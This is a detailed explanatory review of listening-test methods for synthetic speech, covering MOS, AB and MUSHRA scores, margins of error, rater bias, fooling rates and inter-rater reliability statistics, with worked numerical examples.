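The program's scores were also close to a laboratory's. Across 50 kinds of telephone-line damage, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.954 and typically differed by about 0.24 points. That is accurate enough to rank lines from terrible to clear, but not to distinguish two good voices whose scores differ by 0.1. Scores for the same material drifted up or down together from one day to the next. Naderi and Cutler removed most of that drift by subtracting each day's score for unprocessed speech, which raised the agreement between days from 0.72 to 0.91. Including the same reference clips in every test therefore makes results easier to compare across tests.

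### From ratings to a margin of error

Suppose ten people each rate one clip from a new voice, and their grades are 4, 3, 5, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 3. The grades add up to 37, so the MOS is 3.7. To measure its uncertainty, the tester subtracts 3.7 from each grade, squares the results and adds them up, which gives 8.1. Dividing by nine (one less than the number of ratings) gives 0.9, whose square root is the standard deviation, 0.95. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives the *standard error*, 0.30. With only ten ratings, the tester multiplies the standard error by 2.26 to get a 95% margin of error of ±0.68. The *confidence interval* runs from about 3.0 to 4.4, or from "fair" to somewhat better than "good".

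A 95% confidence interval means that if the tester repeated the procedure many times with new listeners, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the average rating that an unlimited number of such listeners would give. The interval doesn't account for a bias that all the listeners share, and it is accurate only if the ratings are independent.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

In most tests, each person rates many clips, so the ratings are not independent. Suppose the same ten people each rate ten clips, and each person gives all ten the same grade as before. The tester now has 100 ratings, and the usual formula shrinks the margin from ±0.68 to ±0.18. The margin should still be ±0.68, because the 90 extra ratings only repeat the first ten.

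Real listeners are less rigid, and a correction called the *design effect* allows for that. If every listener gives *m* ratings, and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same listener, then

effective number of ratings = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If ten listeners give ten ratings each and *ρ* is 0.2, the 100 ratings are equivalent to 100 / 2.8, or about 36, independent ratings. The margin is then about ±0.3, which is about two-thirds wider than the usual formula gives.

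Camp and colleagues at Google checked the usual standard errors by repeating 113 of the company's mean opinion score (MOS) and AB tests, all first run within the previous year or so. Each test had about 1,000 clips and one rating per clip, but one listener could rate many clips. If the usual standard errors were right, the MOS would have changed by an average of 0.024 between the original test and the repeat. It changed by 0.068, or 2.83 times as much. In the AB tests, the expected average change was 0.029 and the actual change was 0.050.

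Camp and colleagues got much better predictions by treating all of a listener's ratings as one block. A computer builds an imaginary panel by drawing listeners at random from the real one, some more than once, and keeping every rating each one gave. It repeats this 10,000 times and measures how much the average score varies. This method predicted changes of 0.069 for MOS and 0.045 for AB, close to the real ones. When the researchers shuffled the MOS ratings among made-up listeners, the standard errors shrank back to about the usual size. The usual formula had evidently gone wrong because each person's ratings were similar to one another.

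Reusing sentences causes a similar error. If thirty people rate the same five sentences and the voice stumbles over one, all thirty ratings of that sentence are lowered. Camp and colleagues couldn't measure this effect in their tests because each clip received only one rating. For tests that reuse clips, they suggest a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates how much each listener and each clip raises or lowers the ratings.

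### AB tests against separate MOS tests

Camp and colleagues also asked which kind of test is better for comparing two systems. They chose 40 pairs of systems for which Google had an AB test and a separate MOS test of each system, all with the same test sentences. When they repeated all the tests, the new AB scores had a correlation of 0.975 with the old ones, compared with only 0.835 for the difference between the two systems' MOS results.

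MOS looks much more reliable when the systems differ widely. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.956 for single MOS tests, and 0.945 for differences between systems that Camp and colleagues paired at random. MOS is less reliable when a team compares its new voice with a close rival, because the true difference is small and the noise from two separate tests can obscure it.

The result favours AB tests over two *separate* MOS tests, which may have had different listeners. Many researchers instead have the same people rate all the systems in one MOS test, which Camp and colleagues say may be more reliable than the tests they studied. Their AB and MOS tests also didn't measure quite the same thing, because AB listeners chose the version that sounded "better" while MOS listeners rated how "natural" a voice sounded.

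### How many ratings a small difference needs

For large numbers of independent ratings, the margin of error is 1.96 × *σ*/√*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *n* is the number of ratings. Halving the margin takes four times as many ratings. In *Analysis of mean opinion scores in subjective evaluation of synthetic speech*, Yasuda and Toda (2023) calculated that ratings from imaginary listeners who give only the top or bottom grade have a standard deviation of 1.6, which is high for a five-point scale. The last column of this table applies the formula to the standard deviation of 0.95 from the example above.

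| Margin for each system | Gap between two systems | Ratings per system (Yasuda and Toda) | Ratings per system (standard deviation 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.3 | 0.6 | 120 | 40 |
| ±0.1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 350 |
| ±0.05 | 0.1 | 3,920 | 1,400 |
| ±0.03 | 0.06 | 11,094 | 3,800 |

The second column follows Yasuda and Toda's rule that two systems must differ by twice the margin, so that their intervals don't overlap. An ordinary significance test on the difference is less strict, but the rule is a sensible target for planning because the test will detect a true gap of that size about four times in five.

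Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings for each MOS. With a standard deviation of 0.95, 150 independent ratings give a margin of error of ±0.15, enough to separate systems that are 0.3 apart. Yasuda and Toda also examined the VoiceMOS Challenge data, which many developers use to train programs that predict MOS. The data cover 175 speech systems with an average of 227 ratings each, which is too few to rank systems with similar scores confidently.

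All these figures assume independent ratings. If the standard errors are 2.83 times too small, and each new listener rates as many clips as the old ones, a tester would need eight times as many ratings to make up for it. Detecting a gap of 0.1 would then take about 11,000 ratings per system instead of 1,400. Recruiting more people and giving each of them fewer clips is cheaper. If that isn't possible, Camp and colleagues suggest a comparison test, since the number of listeners made less difference to the reliability of their AB tests.

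### A recent test of 20 speech systems

Most developers of synthetic voices publish listening scores, but they use different listeners and texts. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (*TTSDS2*, 2025) therefore tested 20 open voice-cloning systems, released from 2022 to 2024, under the same conditions. In the developers' own tests, three of these systems had scored within 0.05 points of recordings of real people, and four had scored higher than the recordings. According to the table above, establishing a match that close takes well over a thousand ratings per system.

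Minixhofer and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers in Britain and the United States, asked them to wear headphones in a quiet place, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Each person heard only one of four kinds of material: clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube speech or children's speech. In the MOS part, they rated the naturalness of 30 clips, in groups of five that always included a real recording. In the other two parts, they compared synthetic clips with real ones, judging naturalness in 18 pairs and the speaker's identity in another 18. The order of the three parts varied between participants so that tiredness would not always affect the same one. Participants took a median of 32 minutes and were paid $10.

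That design gives at most 240 MOS ratings per system, and the margins of error were between ±0.12 and ±0.17. The highest-scoring system, E2-TTS, had a MOS of 3.41, but its interval overlaps those of the next six systems. Halving the margins would take about 800 listeners and $8,000 in payments. If Minixhofer and colleagues used the ordinary formula, the true margins are wider, because each listener rated many clips.

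Real recordings had a mean opinion score (MOS) of 3.70, clearly above every synthetic voice. Only Vevo had a different result in direct comparisons. Its MOS was 3.36, but its comparative MOS (CMOS) against real speech was 0.08 ± 0.18, so listeners showed no clear preference for the human. Developers who ran only the comparison test could therefore have reported that Vevo matched human speech, despite the gap of a third of a point in MOS.

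Readers can spot such conflicts only when a paper describes its tests in enough detail. Wester and colleagues surveyed papers on synthetic speech from Interspeech 2014, a large speech conference. About 40% of the MOS and preference studies had ten listeners or fewer, and two didn't give the number. Papers often left out the exact question listeners were asked, the number of test samples, the language, whether the listeners were native speakers, and whether they wore headphones. Without the question, a reader can't tell whether a score measures naturalness or clean sound. The number of listeners matters just as much, because 1,000 ratings from ten people can be far less precise than 1,000 from two hundred.

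## How the test setting changes the ratings

Before anyone listens, testers make choices such as which other systems to include, what to ask and where to recruit. These choices can move a score by a full point on the five-point scale, and some of them change which system wins. A margin of error covers chance differences in who took part, but not the effect of these choices.

### Stronger and weaker rivals

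Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the clips are. Researchers call this *range-equalizing bias*. Even if every voice in a test is good, listeners give the worst one low ratings, which it would not get if the other voices were worse.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured the effect by starting from a large test of 187 systems, including recordings of real people. They then ran new tests on the 93 systems with the highest scores, the top 46, the top 23 and the top 11. Listeners in every test heard roughly 180 clips each, so those in the smaller tests heard more clips from each system.

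When listeners heard only the top 11 systems, many gave the lowest grade to some clips, which nobody had done for those systems in the original test. The largest drop was for an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, which fell 1.28 points from its original score of 4.12, taking it from "good" to slightly below "fair". The best systems' scores barely changed, and the largest gain in any of the new tests was 0.15 points. Listeners still gave high grades more often than low ones, which shows that they kept some sense of absolute quality.

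The original listeners were Japanese and the new ones were native English speakers, so the change of audience could explain part of the drop. But the same Blizzard entry's rating fell by 0.89 points in the test of 23 systems and by 1.28 in the test of 11, and both tests used native English speakers. The stronger competing systems in the test of 11 probably explain at least the additional 0.39-point drop.

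Narrow tests also seem better at separating similar systems. The original test found statistically significant differences in 2 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems, while the test of only those 11 found them in 25. Some of the increase may be statistical. The significance test treats all ratings in the test of 11 as independent, although each of the 24 listeners rated 16 clips per system. The original test may also have required stronger evidence for each pair, because its 187 systems make 17,391 pairs and testers need a stricter threshold when they make many comparisons.

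Adding better systems has a similar effect, which is probably one reason old Blizzard Challenge voices scored lower in repeat tests. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) retested voices from the 2013 contest alongside four modern ones. Cooper and Yamagishi report that three older voices lost a full point each. A significant difference between two of them disappeared, presumably because listeners needed the top of the scale for the modern voices. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from the Irish research centre ADAPT, describes four experiments by the same team and concludes that the MOS behaves like a relative score. A developer could therefore raise a new voice's MOS by testing it alongside bad ones.

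Time alone doesn't seem to lower scores, at least over a year. When Camp and colleagues repeated Google's MOS tests with the same set-up, the average score changed by only 0.015 points, which is within the margin of error. Each test contained a single system, so there were no competing systems that could change between tests. The effect of time over longer periods is less clear. Published scores for Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech system, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests used different listeners and sentences, so Cooper and Yamagishi don't treat the fall as a measurement, but they suspect that stronger competition contributed to it.

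ADAPT's summary recommends MUSHRA for now. MUSHRA's original and anchors give listeners fixed points of comparison, but they don't remove the bias. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores shifted with the mix of good and bad clips even though the anchors stayed the same.

In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners rate one system at a time, without its competitors, against a fixed original and a fixed anchor. After Lechler and Balić adjusted the scores so that the original and the anchor matched those in an ordinary MUSHRA test, the scores for four codecs (programs that compress speech) were within 0.53 points of the ordinary test's on a 100-point scale. Both versions of MUSHRA showed a significant difference between two of the codecs, but a five-point test did not.

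### The question and the panel

Testers seldom define naturalness, and a few extra words in the instructions can change what listeners take it to mean. In *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis*, Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014) played recordings of two real people to 32 native English speakers. Some of the sentences came from conversation, and the speakers had read the others aloud. One group of listeners rated how natural each sentence sounded "if you were having a conversation". They gave conversational speech 4.04 and read speech 2.62, which would be a poor score for a synthetic voice. Another group, whose instructions said "if somebody was reading aloud" instead, gave 3.74 and 3.67, too close to show a preference.

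The conversations and the sentences read aloud had different words, so Dall and colleagues ran another test in which a speaker read out transcripts of her own earlier conversation. Listeners preferred the conversational version under both instructions, by 1.10 points with the conversation instruction and 0.71 with the reading instruction. The instruction had a stronger effect when people saw only text and imagined it spoken. Those who imagined a conversation preferred transcribed talk by 1.08 points, and those who imagined someone reading aloud preferred written prose by 0.69.

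The gaps in reporting that Wester and colleagues found in papers from 2014 have persisted. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022. Most authors still didn't report the scale's labels, its steps or the instructions, and those who did used different versions. The number of grades also varies. Google's MOS tests allow half points, so listeners have nine grades instead of five.

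Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, tested how much such details matter. They used recordings of a person reading 50 sentences, and versions of the same sentences from three text-to-speech systems, FastSpeech2, Tacotron2 and VITS. They ran more than ten MOS tests with the same clips, changing the listeners or the instructions, and got at least three different rankings of the systems. The table shows nine of the listener panels, some recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and some through Prolific, a similar service for recruiting people online.

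| Panel and question | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, any worker | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Mechanical Turk, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Mechanical Turk, United States | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| Mechanical Turk, Britain | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| Prolific, United States | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
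| Prolific, US native speakers | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| The same, asked about distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| The same, with a list of qualities to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

Screening the listeners changed the result. Chiang and colleagues had 90 experienced workers pick the more natural clip in ten pairs, each with one synthetic voice and one human voice. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice. The 29 workers who chose it in more than seven pairs could then take the rating test, and they put Tacotron2 ahead of FastSpeech2 by 0.34 points. Unscreened workers had put it 0.08 points behind, which is within the margin of error, so they had failed to separate two systems that the screened workers could tell apart.

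The gap between VITS and the human recordings also depended heavily on the panel. It was 0.08 points for Americans on Mechanical Turk and a full point for Americans on Prolific. A developer who recruited only on Mechanical Turk could have announced that VITS matched human speech.

The effect of the instructions is harder to judge, because Chiang and colleagues recruited only nine people for each Prolific test. Two of their panels answered the same question about the same clips, and the only reported difference was that one consisted entirely of native English speakers. One panel rated VITS 0.10 points above Tacotron2, while the other rated it 0.09 below. When the researchers added a list of qualities to consider, such as fluency, intonation and noise, VITS came last, but by only 0.01 points, and nine different people might easily have produced a different order.

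The distortion question gave a more convincing result. VITS scored 3.98 for lack of distortion but 3.14 for naturalness, while the other two systems' scores barely differed between the two questions. VITS apparently sounded clean but not especially natural, and the two questions measured different qualities.

Labels such as "good" may also mean different things in different countries. *ODAQ* (2024), a collection of sound-quality ratings, includes results from the same MUSHRA test run at an American and a German laboratory. The American scores were generally higher, by about 6 to 12 points for the muffled anchors and by less for better clips. Training also affects ratings. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), listeners who were skilled at spotting faults in sound but new to MUSHRA rated the milder anchor nearly as low as the harsher one.

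### When a human recording sets the standard

Listeners in a MUSHRA test hear a labelled original recording, and may rate a synthetic voice highly for copying it instead of for sounding natural. This *reference-matching bias* can lower the score of a natural voice that stresses a different word, and raise the score of a voice that faithfully copies a dull recording.

*The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) names this bias as a weakness of MUSHRA for synthetic speech, along with *judgment ambiguity*, which occurs when listeners without clear guidance have to decide for themselves which faults matter. One listener may mark a voice down for an odd pause, and another for a faint buzz.

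There are two fairly simple remedies. Testers can keep the human recording among the clips but remove the labelled copy, so that listeners have no reference to match and can score a synthetic voice higher. However, a low score for the human recording then no longer shows that a listener was careless, because listeners don't know which clip is the original. Testers can also spell out which faults should lower the score. Detailed guidance should make listeners more consistent, but it does so partly by telling them what to notice.

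### High ratings and passing as human

Varadhan and colleagues also asked whether a voice with high ratings can pass as a person. They recruited 135 native speakers of American English through Prolific and collected more than 30,300 ratings. In their test, a listener hears one clip to the end and has to label it human or machine. The *fooling rate* is the percentage of a system's clips that listeners label as human:

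fooling rate = 100 × ("human" answers) / (listeners × clips per listener)

The first test covered five open systems on three standard collections of read speech. StyleTTS2 did best, with an average fooling rate of 51%, against 74% for real recordings. Its developers had reported a comparison score of +0.28 on one of these collections, meaning that listeners slightly preferred it to the human reader. But on the same collection, its fooling rate was 61%, against 78% for the human reader.

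Varadhan and colleagues then had the systems imitate professional actors speaking expressively, and added two commercial systems, PlayHT and ElevenLabs. They also ran a MUSHRA test.

| Voice | Fooling rate (%) | MUSHRA score |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | 71.49 | 85.37 |
| Human recordings | 70.68 | 74.78 |
| ElevenLabs | 69.85 | 80.39 |
| F5-TTS | 50.26 | 70.75 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 44.61 | 68.21 |
| XTTS | 41.80 | 76.58 |
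| StyleTTS2 | 38.60 | 71.21 |
| VoiceCraft | 30.52 | 49.02 |

The commercial systems passed as human about as often as the actors did. The open systems clearly did so less often, since the gap was larger than the margin of error of about four points. Further training on 40 hours of this kind of speech raised VoiceCraft's rate by 13 points but F5-TTS's by only two.

The two columns agree more than the XTTS result alone suggests. PlayHT comes first and VoiceCraft last in both, and the rank correlation across all eight rows is 0.69. XTTS scored slightly higher than the human recordings on MUSHRA but passed as human far less often. Its MUSHRA lead is only 1.8 points, though, so it is safer to call XTTS about as good as the recordings than better.

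Human recordings scored 74.78, which counts against Varadhan and colleagues' suggestion that reference matching inflated the ratings. Listeners who rewarded closeness to a labelled original should have given its hidden copy nearly full marks. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026), a study of programs that clean up speech, 11 listeners did so, giving the hidden original an average of 99.9. In Varadhan and colleagues' test, three synthetic voices scored higher than the human recordings, so the listeners must have been rewarding something else, perhaps a clear or pleasant sound.

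A simpler explanation is that the two tests treat flaws differently. In a rating, a small flaw lowers the score by a few points, and a rich tone or lively delivery can make up for it. In a fooling test, one metallic syllable can reveal that a voice is AI, since people don't produce them. Conversely, a muffled recording of a person may earn a low rating and still be obviously human. In a smaller test, 15 listeners picked from a list of nine flaws the ones that had given a voice away. They chose a digital-sounding voice for 36% of the open systems' clips, compared with 9% for the commercial systems and 7% for the actors.

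The fooling rate depends on both what listeners hear and how readily they answer "machine". They answered "machine" for 29% of the real actors' clips. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a similar test with spoken dialogues, participants labelled real conversations as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. A system's fooling rate therefore means little without the rate at which listeners labelled real speech as human in the same test.

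Varadhan and colleagues also told listeners what to listen for, including robotic sound, flat delivery, strange pauses and digital artifacts. All of these are faults, so the list may have made listeners more suspicious. Suspicion alone would have lowered the rates for people as well as machines, so it can't easily explain the 29-point gap between XTTS and the actors. But the list may also have made listeners better at noticing the particular faults that XTTS has. Nobody rated the clips without the list, so its effect is unknown. Chiang and colleagues' list of qualities lowered the score of VITS by 0.19 points and that of the human recordings by 0.07, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence because each panel had only nine people. Someone who answers a phone call has no such list and might accept XTTS more often than Varadhan and colleagues' listeners did.

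The test format also changes the results. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, gave three listeners a real clip and a synthetic clip of the same words and asked which was real. Listeners would pick a perfect imitation in half the pairs, but they picked the XTTS-v2 clip in 6%.

Signal detection theory accounts for some of the fall from 41.8%. In the single-clip test, listeners answered "machine" for 58.2% of XTTS clips and 29.3% of real ones, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.75. Listeners with that sensitivity should mistake the synthetic clip for the real one in about 30% of pairs. The rest of the fall probably comes from the listeners and the material. Baroudi and colleagues used recordings of meetings, and all three listeners mentioned background sounds, such as other people talking, that were present only in the real clips.

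### Which rankings survive

A system's rank is much more stable than its score, as long as the systems differ clearly. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021), 304 Japanese listeners rated the 187 systems that later served as the starting point for the narrower tests. Most of the systems came from nine speech contests held between 2008 and 2020, so the researchers could compare the new scores with the original ones, contest by contest. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.98, although the listeners and the competing systems had changed. The scores typically differed by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

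Rankings of systems with similar ratings are much less stable. When Cooper and Yamagishi retested just the top 11 systems, the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the old one. The two pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order, and the systems that swapped places had not differed significantly in that test.

Stricter listeners and stronger competing systems mostly lower the scores or spread them out, which changes the ranking little. A change in what listeners notice can affect the ranking more, because systems have different faults. For example, VITS scored well above Tacotron2 for lack of distortion but not for naturalness, and XTTS ranked third of eight systems for quality but sixth for passing as human.

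Some reversals have no clear explanation. In one of Lechler and Balić's experiments, listeners who heard one system at a time rated the codec Stablecodec below its rival ESC, and did so again in a repeat test. When the researchers replaced the anchor with a less damaged one, Stablecodec scored higher than ESC. They ruled out unusual listeners, differences in location and too few responses as causes. *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* reports another case, in which one speech-cleaning program scored 8.48 points higher in a MUSHRA test than the winner of a contest judged by MOS. The two tests used different clips and different methods, so either difference could explain the reversal.

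Ranks change less than scores from one test to another, so they are also easier to combine. Cooper (2025), in *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, warns against pooling the raw scores of separate MOS tests. Researchers can instead turn each listener's ratings into pairs, recording only which clip that listener scored higher. Programs trained on these pairs to predict listeners' opinions are less affected by range-equalizing bias and can learn from several tests at once.

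## How far raters agree and how many are needed

Two listeners often rate the same clip differently, yet the average over a large panel can be stable. Researchers measure agreement between individuals and the stability of an average with different statistics. Figures such as "69% agreement", "an alpha of 0.42" and "a correlation of 0.53" are on different scales and can't be compared directly.

### Agreement beyond chance

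*Percentage agreement* is the chance that two judges, picked at random, give the same answer about the same item. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, tested whether image generators get facts right. Five people checked images against 288 factual statements and marked each one "pass" or "fail". They were unanimous on 238 statements, split 4–1 on 29 and split 3–2 on 21. Five people make ten pairs, of which six agree in a 4–1 split and four in a 3–2 split, so

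percentage agreement = (238 × 1 + 29 × 0.6 + 21 × 0.4) / 288 = 91.6%

This figure makes the checkers look more reliable than they were, because about 77% of their answers were "pass". Two people who chose "pass" that often without looking at the images would agree on about 64% of the statements by chance.

*Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement expected by chance when two people sort items into categories:

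κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can mislead when nearly every item gets the same label. Suppose two listeners check 100 clips for mispronunciations. Both pass 90 and both flag two, and each flags four that the other passes. They agree on 92% of the clips. But each passes 94 clips, so chance would produce about 89% agreement, and kappa is only 0.29. If each listener had flagged half of the clips, the same 92% would give a kappa of 0.84. A low kappa may therefore reflect rare faults rather than careless listeners.

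*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of judges, to panels in which not everybody rates everything, and to scales on which a 5 is further from a 1 than from a 4. It compares the disagreement about each item with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled the ratings among all the items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For the 288 image checks, the observed disagreement is 8.4% and the expected disagreement is 36%, which gives an alpha of 0.77. By the usual rule of thumb, ratings are reliable at 0.80 or more and tentatively reliable from 0.67 to 0.80. But alpha measures the reliability of single ratings, so a test that fails this rule may still produce reliable averages. Alpha also falls when the items are alike, because similar items lower the expected disagreement.

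The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between clips. If the clips' true scores have a variance of 1, and differences between raters and momentary errors add a variance of 3, a single rating has an ICC of 1/4. Researchers can also calculate an ICC for a panel's average, and they can choose whether to count a rater's strictness across all clips as error. An ICC is hard to interpret unless the paper makes both choices clear. In *Can Hierarchical Cross-Modal Fusion Predict Human Perception of AI Dubbed Content?*, Dasare, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected 1,350 ratings of dubbed video from 30 people. They report an ICC of 0.69 for individual ratings and 0.59 for averaged ones. Averaging should raise reliability, so at least one of those labels is probably wrong. Their table instead attributes the two figures to different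 statistical models. A reader can't tell whether one person's rating was fairly reliable or the whole panel's average was only moderately so.

To get a *split-half correlation*, researchers randomly divide each clip's raters into two groups, average the ratings in each group, and correlate the two sets of averages. Each average uses only half the raters, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full panel's average. It also doesn't reflect differences in level, and would still be 1 if one group's averages were all exactly one point lower than the other's.

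### From one rater to a panel

Averaging over *k* raters keeps the real differences between clips and divides the variance of independent errors by *k*. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, the reliability *R* of the average is therefore

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910. Here, reliability means the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of the same size. Turned round, the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability:

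*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

In a test of synthetic Persian speech, averaging made the ratings much more reliable. Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery (2025), in *ParsVoice*, analysed ratings that 22 native speakers gave to 90 clips, with a median of seven raters per clip. Alpha was 0.418 for naturalness, 0.368 for intelligibility and only 0.146 for similarity to the imitated speaker. All three would fail the rule of thumb, but the seven-rater averages had estimated reliabilities of 0.819, 0.808 and 0.591. Putting the alphas into the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.83, 0.80 and 0.54, close to the estimates from the paper's fuller statistical model.

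Agreement on the same clips also depended on the task. Raters agreed poorly when they graded how well the speech matched the text from 1 to 5, but two other native speakers who wrote down what they heard, without seeing the intended text, differed on only 20 of 942 words. (Percentage agreement is a fair measure here because two people are very unlikely to write the same word by chance.) People who hear the same words may still disagree about how many points to deduct for a mistake.

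### What a correlation of 0.53 means

Shen and colleagues at Meta also split their raters in half. In their main data set, an average of 6.8 people rated each dialogue, and the two halves' average scores for human-likeness correlated at 0.533. In a second set of 490 dialogues from a different voice assistant, with at least five raters each, the correlation was 0.532. They describe this as strong agreement.

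Half a panel is about 3.4 people, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives these estimates for the main data set:

- reliability of one rater: 0.533 / (3.4 − 2.4 × 0.533) ≈ 0.25
- reliability of the full panel: 2 × 0.533 / (1 + 0.533) ≈ 0.70
- raters needed for a reliability of 0.9: (0.9 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.1) = 27

Twelve raters would be enough for a reliability of 0.8, but 0.9 would take 27. Having 27 people rate every dialogue would raise the listening time from about 600 hours to about 2,400.

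Shen and colleagues' "empirical upper bound" of 0.533 on how well an automatic predictor can match human raters is too low for the comparison they make. The figure is a correlation between two noisy averages, each from about 3.4 people. They compare their predictors with the average of the full panel, which is less noisy, and a perfect predictor would have no noise. The highest correlation to expect between a perfect predictor and an average with reliability *R* is √*R*. The full panel's average has a reliability of about 0.70, so the ceiling is about √0.70, or 0.83.

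The difference changes how good a predictor looks. The paper's own predictor reached 0.465 on the second data set, which seems close to a limit of 0.53 but is far from 0.83. On the main data set it reached 0.401, about what would be expected from one additional human rater (√(0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.42).

Some of these estimates are less certain because they depend on the number of raters, which varied between dialogues. If five were more typical than 6.8, the reliability of one rater would be about 0.31, and 20 people would be enough to reach 0.9. The estimates of 0.70 for the full panel and 0.83 for the ceiling don't depend on that number, but they do assume equal halves and independent errors. All these calculations would count a bias shared by all the raters as true quality. The ceiling applies to the expected correlation, and a small test set could produce a higher one by luck.

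The reliability of 0.25 is low partly because the dialogues differed little in quality, so it doesn't show that the raters were careless. The averages of the two halves had a mean squared difference of 0.301. Together with the correlation, this implies that one person's rating typically missed the true score by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The true scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, probably because all the dialogues came from a single speech system. If that standard deviation had been twice as large, raters making the same errors would each have had a reliability of 0.57.

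Some tests need fewer than 27 ratings per clip. Google's tests had only one rating per clip, but errors on individual clips largely cancelled out over about 1,000 clips. Large panels are important when developers need reliable scores for individual clips, such as when they test an automatic predictor clip by clip.

### Agreement on 99,000 pairs

People who compare clips in pairs can also disagree. For *SpeechJudge*, a Chinese annotation company supplied 69 trained workers, who spent two months comparing 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips. They chose among five answers, from "A is significantly more natural" to "B is significantly more natural", with a tie in the middle. Two people judged each pair, and a third joined only if they disagreed. Each pair received an average of 2.49 judgments, so roughly half of the pairs needed a third person. At market rates the work would cost about $70,000.

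The researchers then reduced the five answers to three: A, B or tie. All annotators agreed on 51.5% of the pairs. On another 17.2%, two annotators agreed and the only dispute was whether there was a tie. On most of the rest, at least one annotator preferred A and another preferred B. Agreement was lower for expressive speech, such as emotional voices, whispers and video-game characters, than for ordinary speech.

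Two randomly chosen annotators agreed on 50.7% of the pairs. Guessing among three answers would produce at least 33% agreement, so the equivalent of kappa is at most 0.26. After the researchers took a majority vote and discarded the ties, 79,000 pairs remained, and agreement on them was 69.0%. Much of that rise occurred because guessing between two answers produces 50% agreement and because people heard little difference in many of the discarded pairs.

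Most annotators agreed with their colleagues 50% to 80% of the time. The researchers removed the work of one annotator who agreed less than 30% of the time. ITU's objection to dropping dissenters is weaker here than usual, because agreement below 30% is worse than guessing and suggests the annotator was careless or confused.

Raters can also agree for the wrong reason. The researchers noticed that when one clip garbled the words, people tended to prefer the clearer one, regardless of how natural it sounded. They therefore kept only the 44,000 pairs in which a speech recogniser found similar error rates for both clips. The discarded pairs may have included some of the easiest to agree on, but raters' choices in those pairs were poor evidence about naturalness.

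### Speech, video, images and text

In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of the target language rated each clip of translated speech. For dubbed television dialogue, alpha was 0.68 for lip synchronisation, 0.72 for timing and 0.85 for overall quality. For translated podcasts, alpha for overall quality reached 1.00 in some languages, which is surprisingly high for independent impressions because it means almost no disagreement on a five-point scale.

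Yu and colleagues also asked three people to rate their impressions of image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5. All three gave the same score in 57% of cases, differed by one point in 30% and by more in 13%. Alpha was 0.72. The raters had trained together and passed a qualifying test. They also saw an automated judge's findings about each image, which may have made their ratings more alike.

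The table uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how many raters are needed, taking each alpha as an approximation of one rating's reliability.

| What people rated | Reliability of one rating | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a speaker, Persian (Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues) | 0.15 | 24 | 53 |
| Human-likeness of dialogues (Shen and colleagues) | 0.25 | 12 | 27 |
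| Intelligibility, Persian (Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues) | 0.37 | 7 | 16 |
| Naturalness, Persian (Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues) | 0.42 | 6 | 13 |
| Lip synchronisation in dubbed video (Koudounas and colleagues) | 0.68 | 2 | 5 |
| Quality, aesthetics and satisfaction, images (Yu and colleagues) | 0.72 | 2 | 4 |

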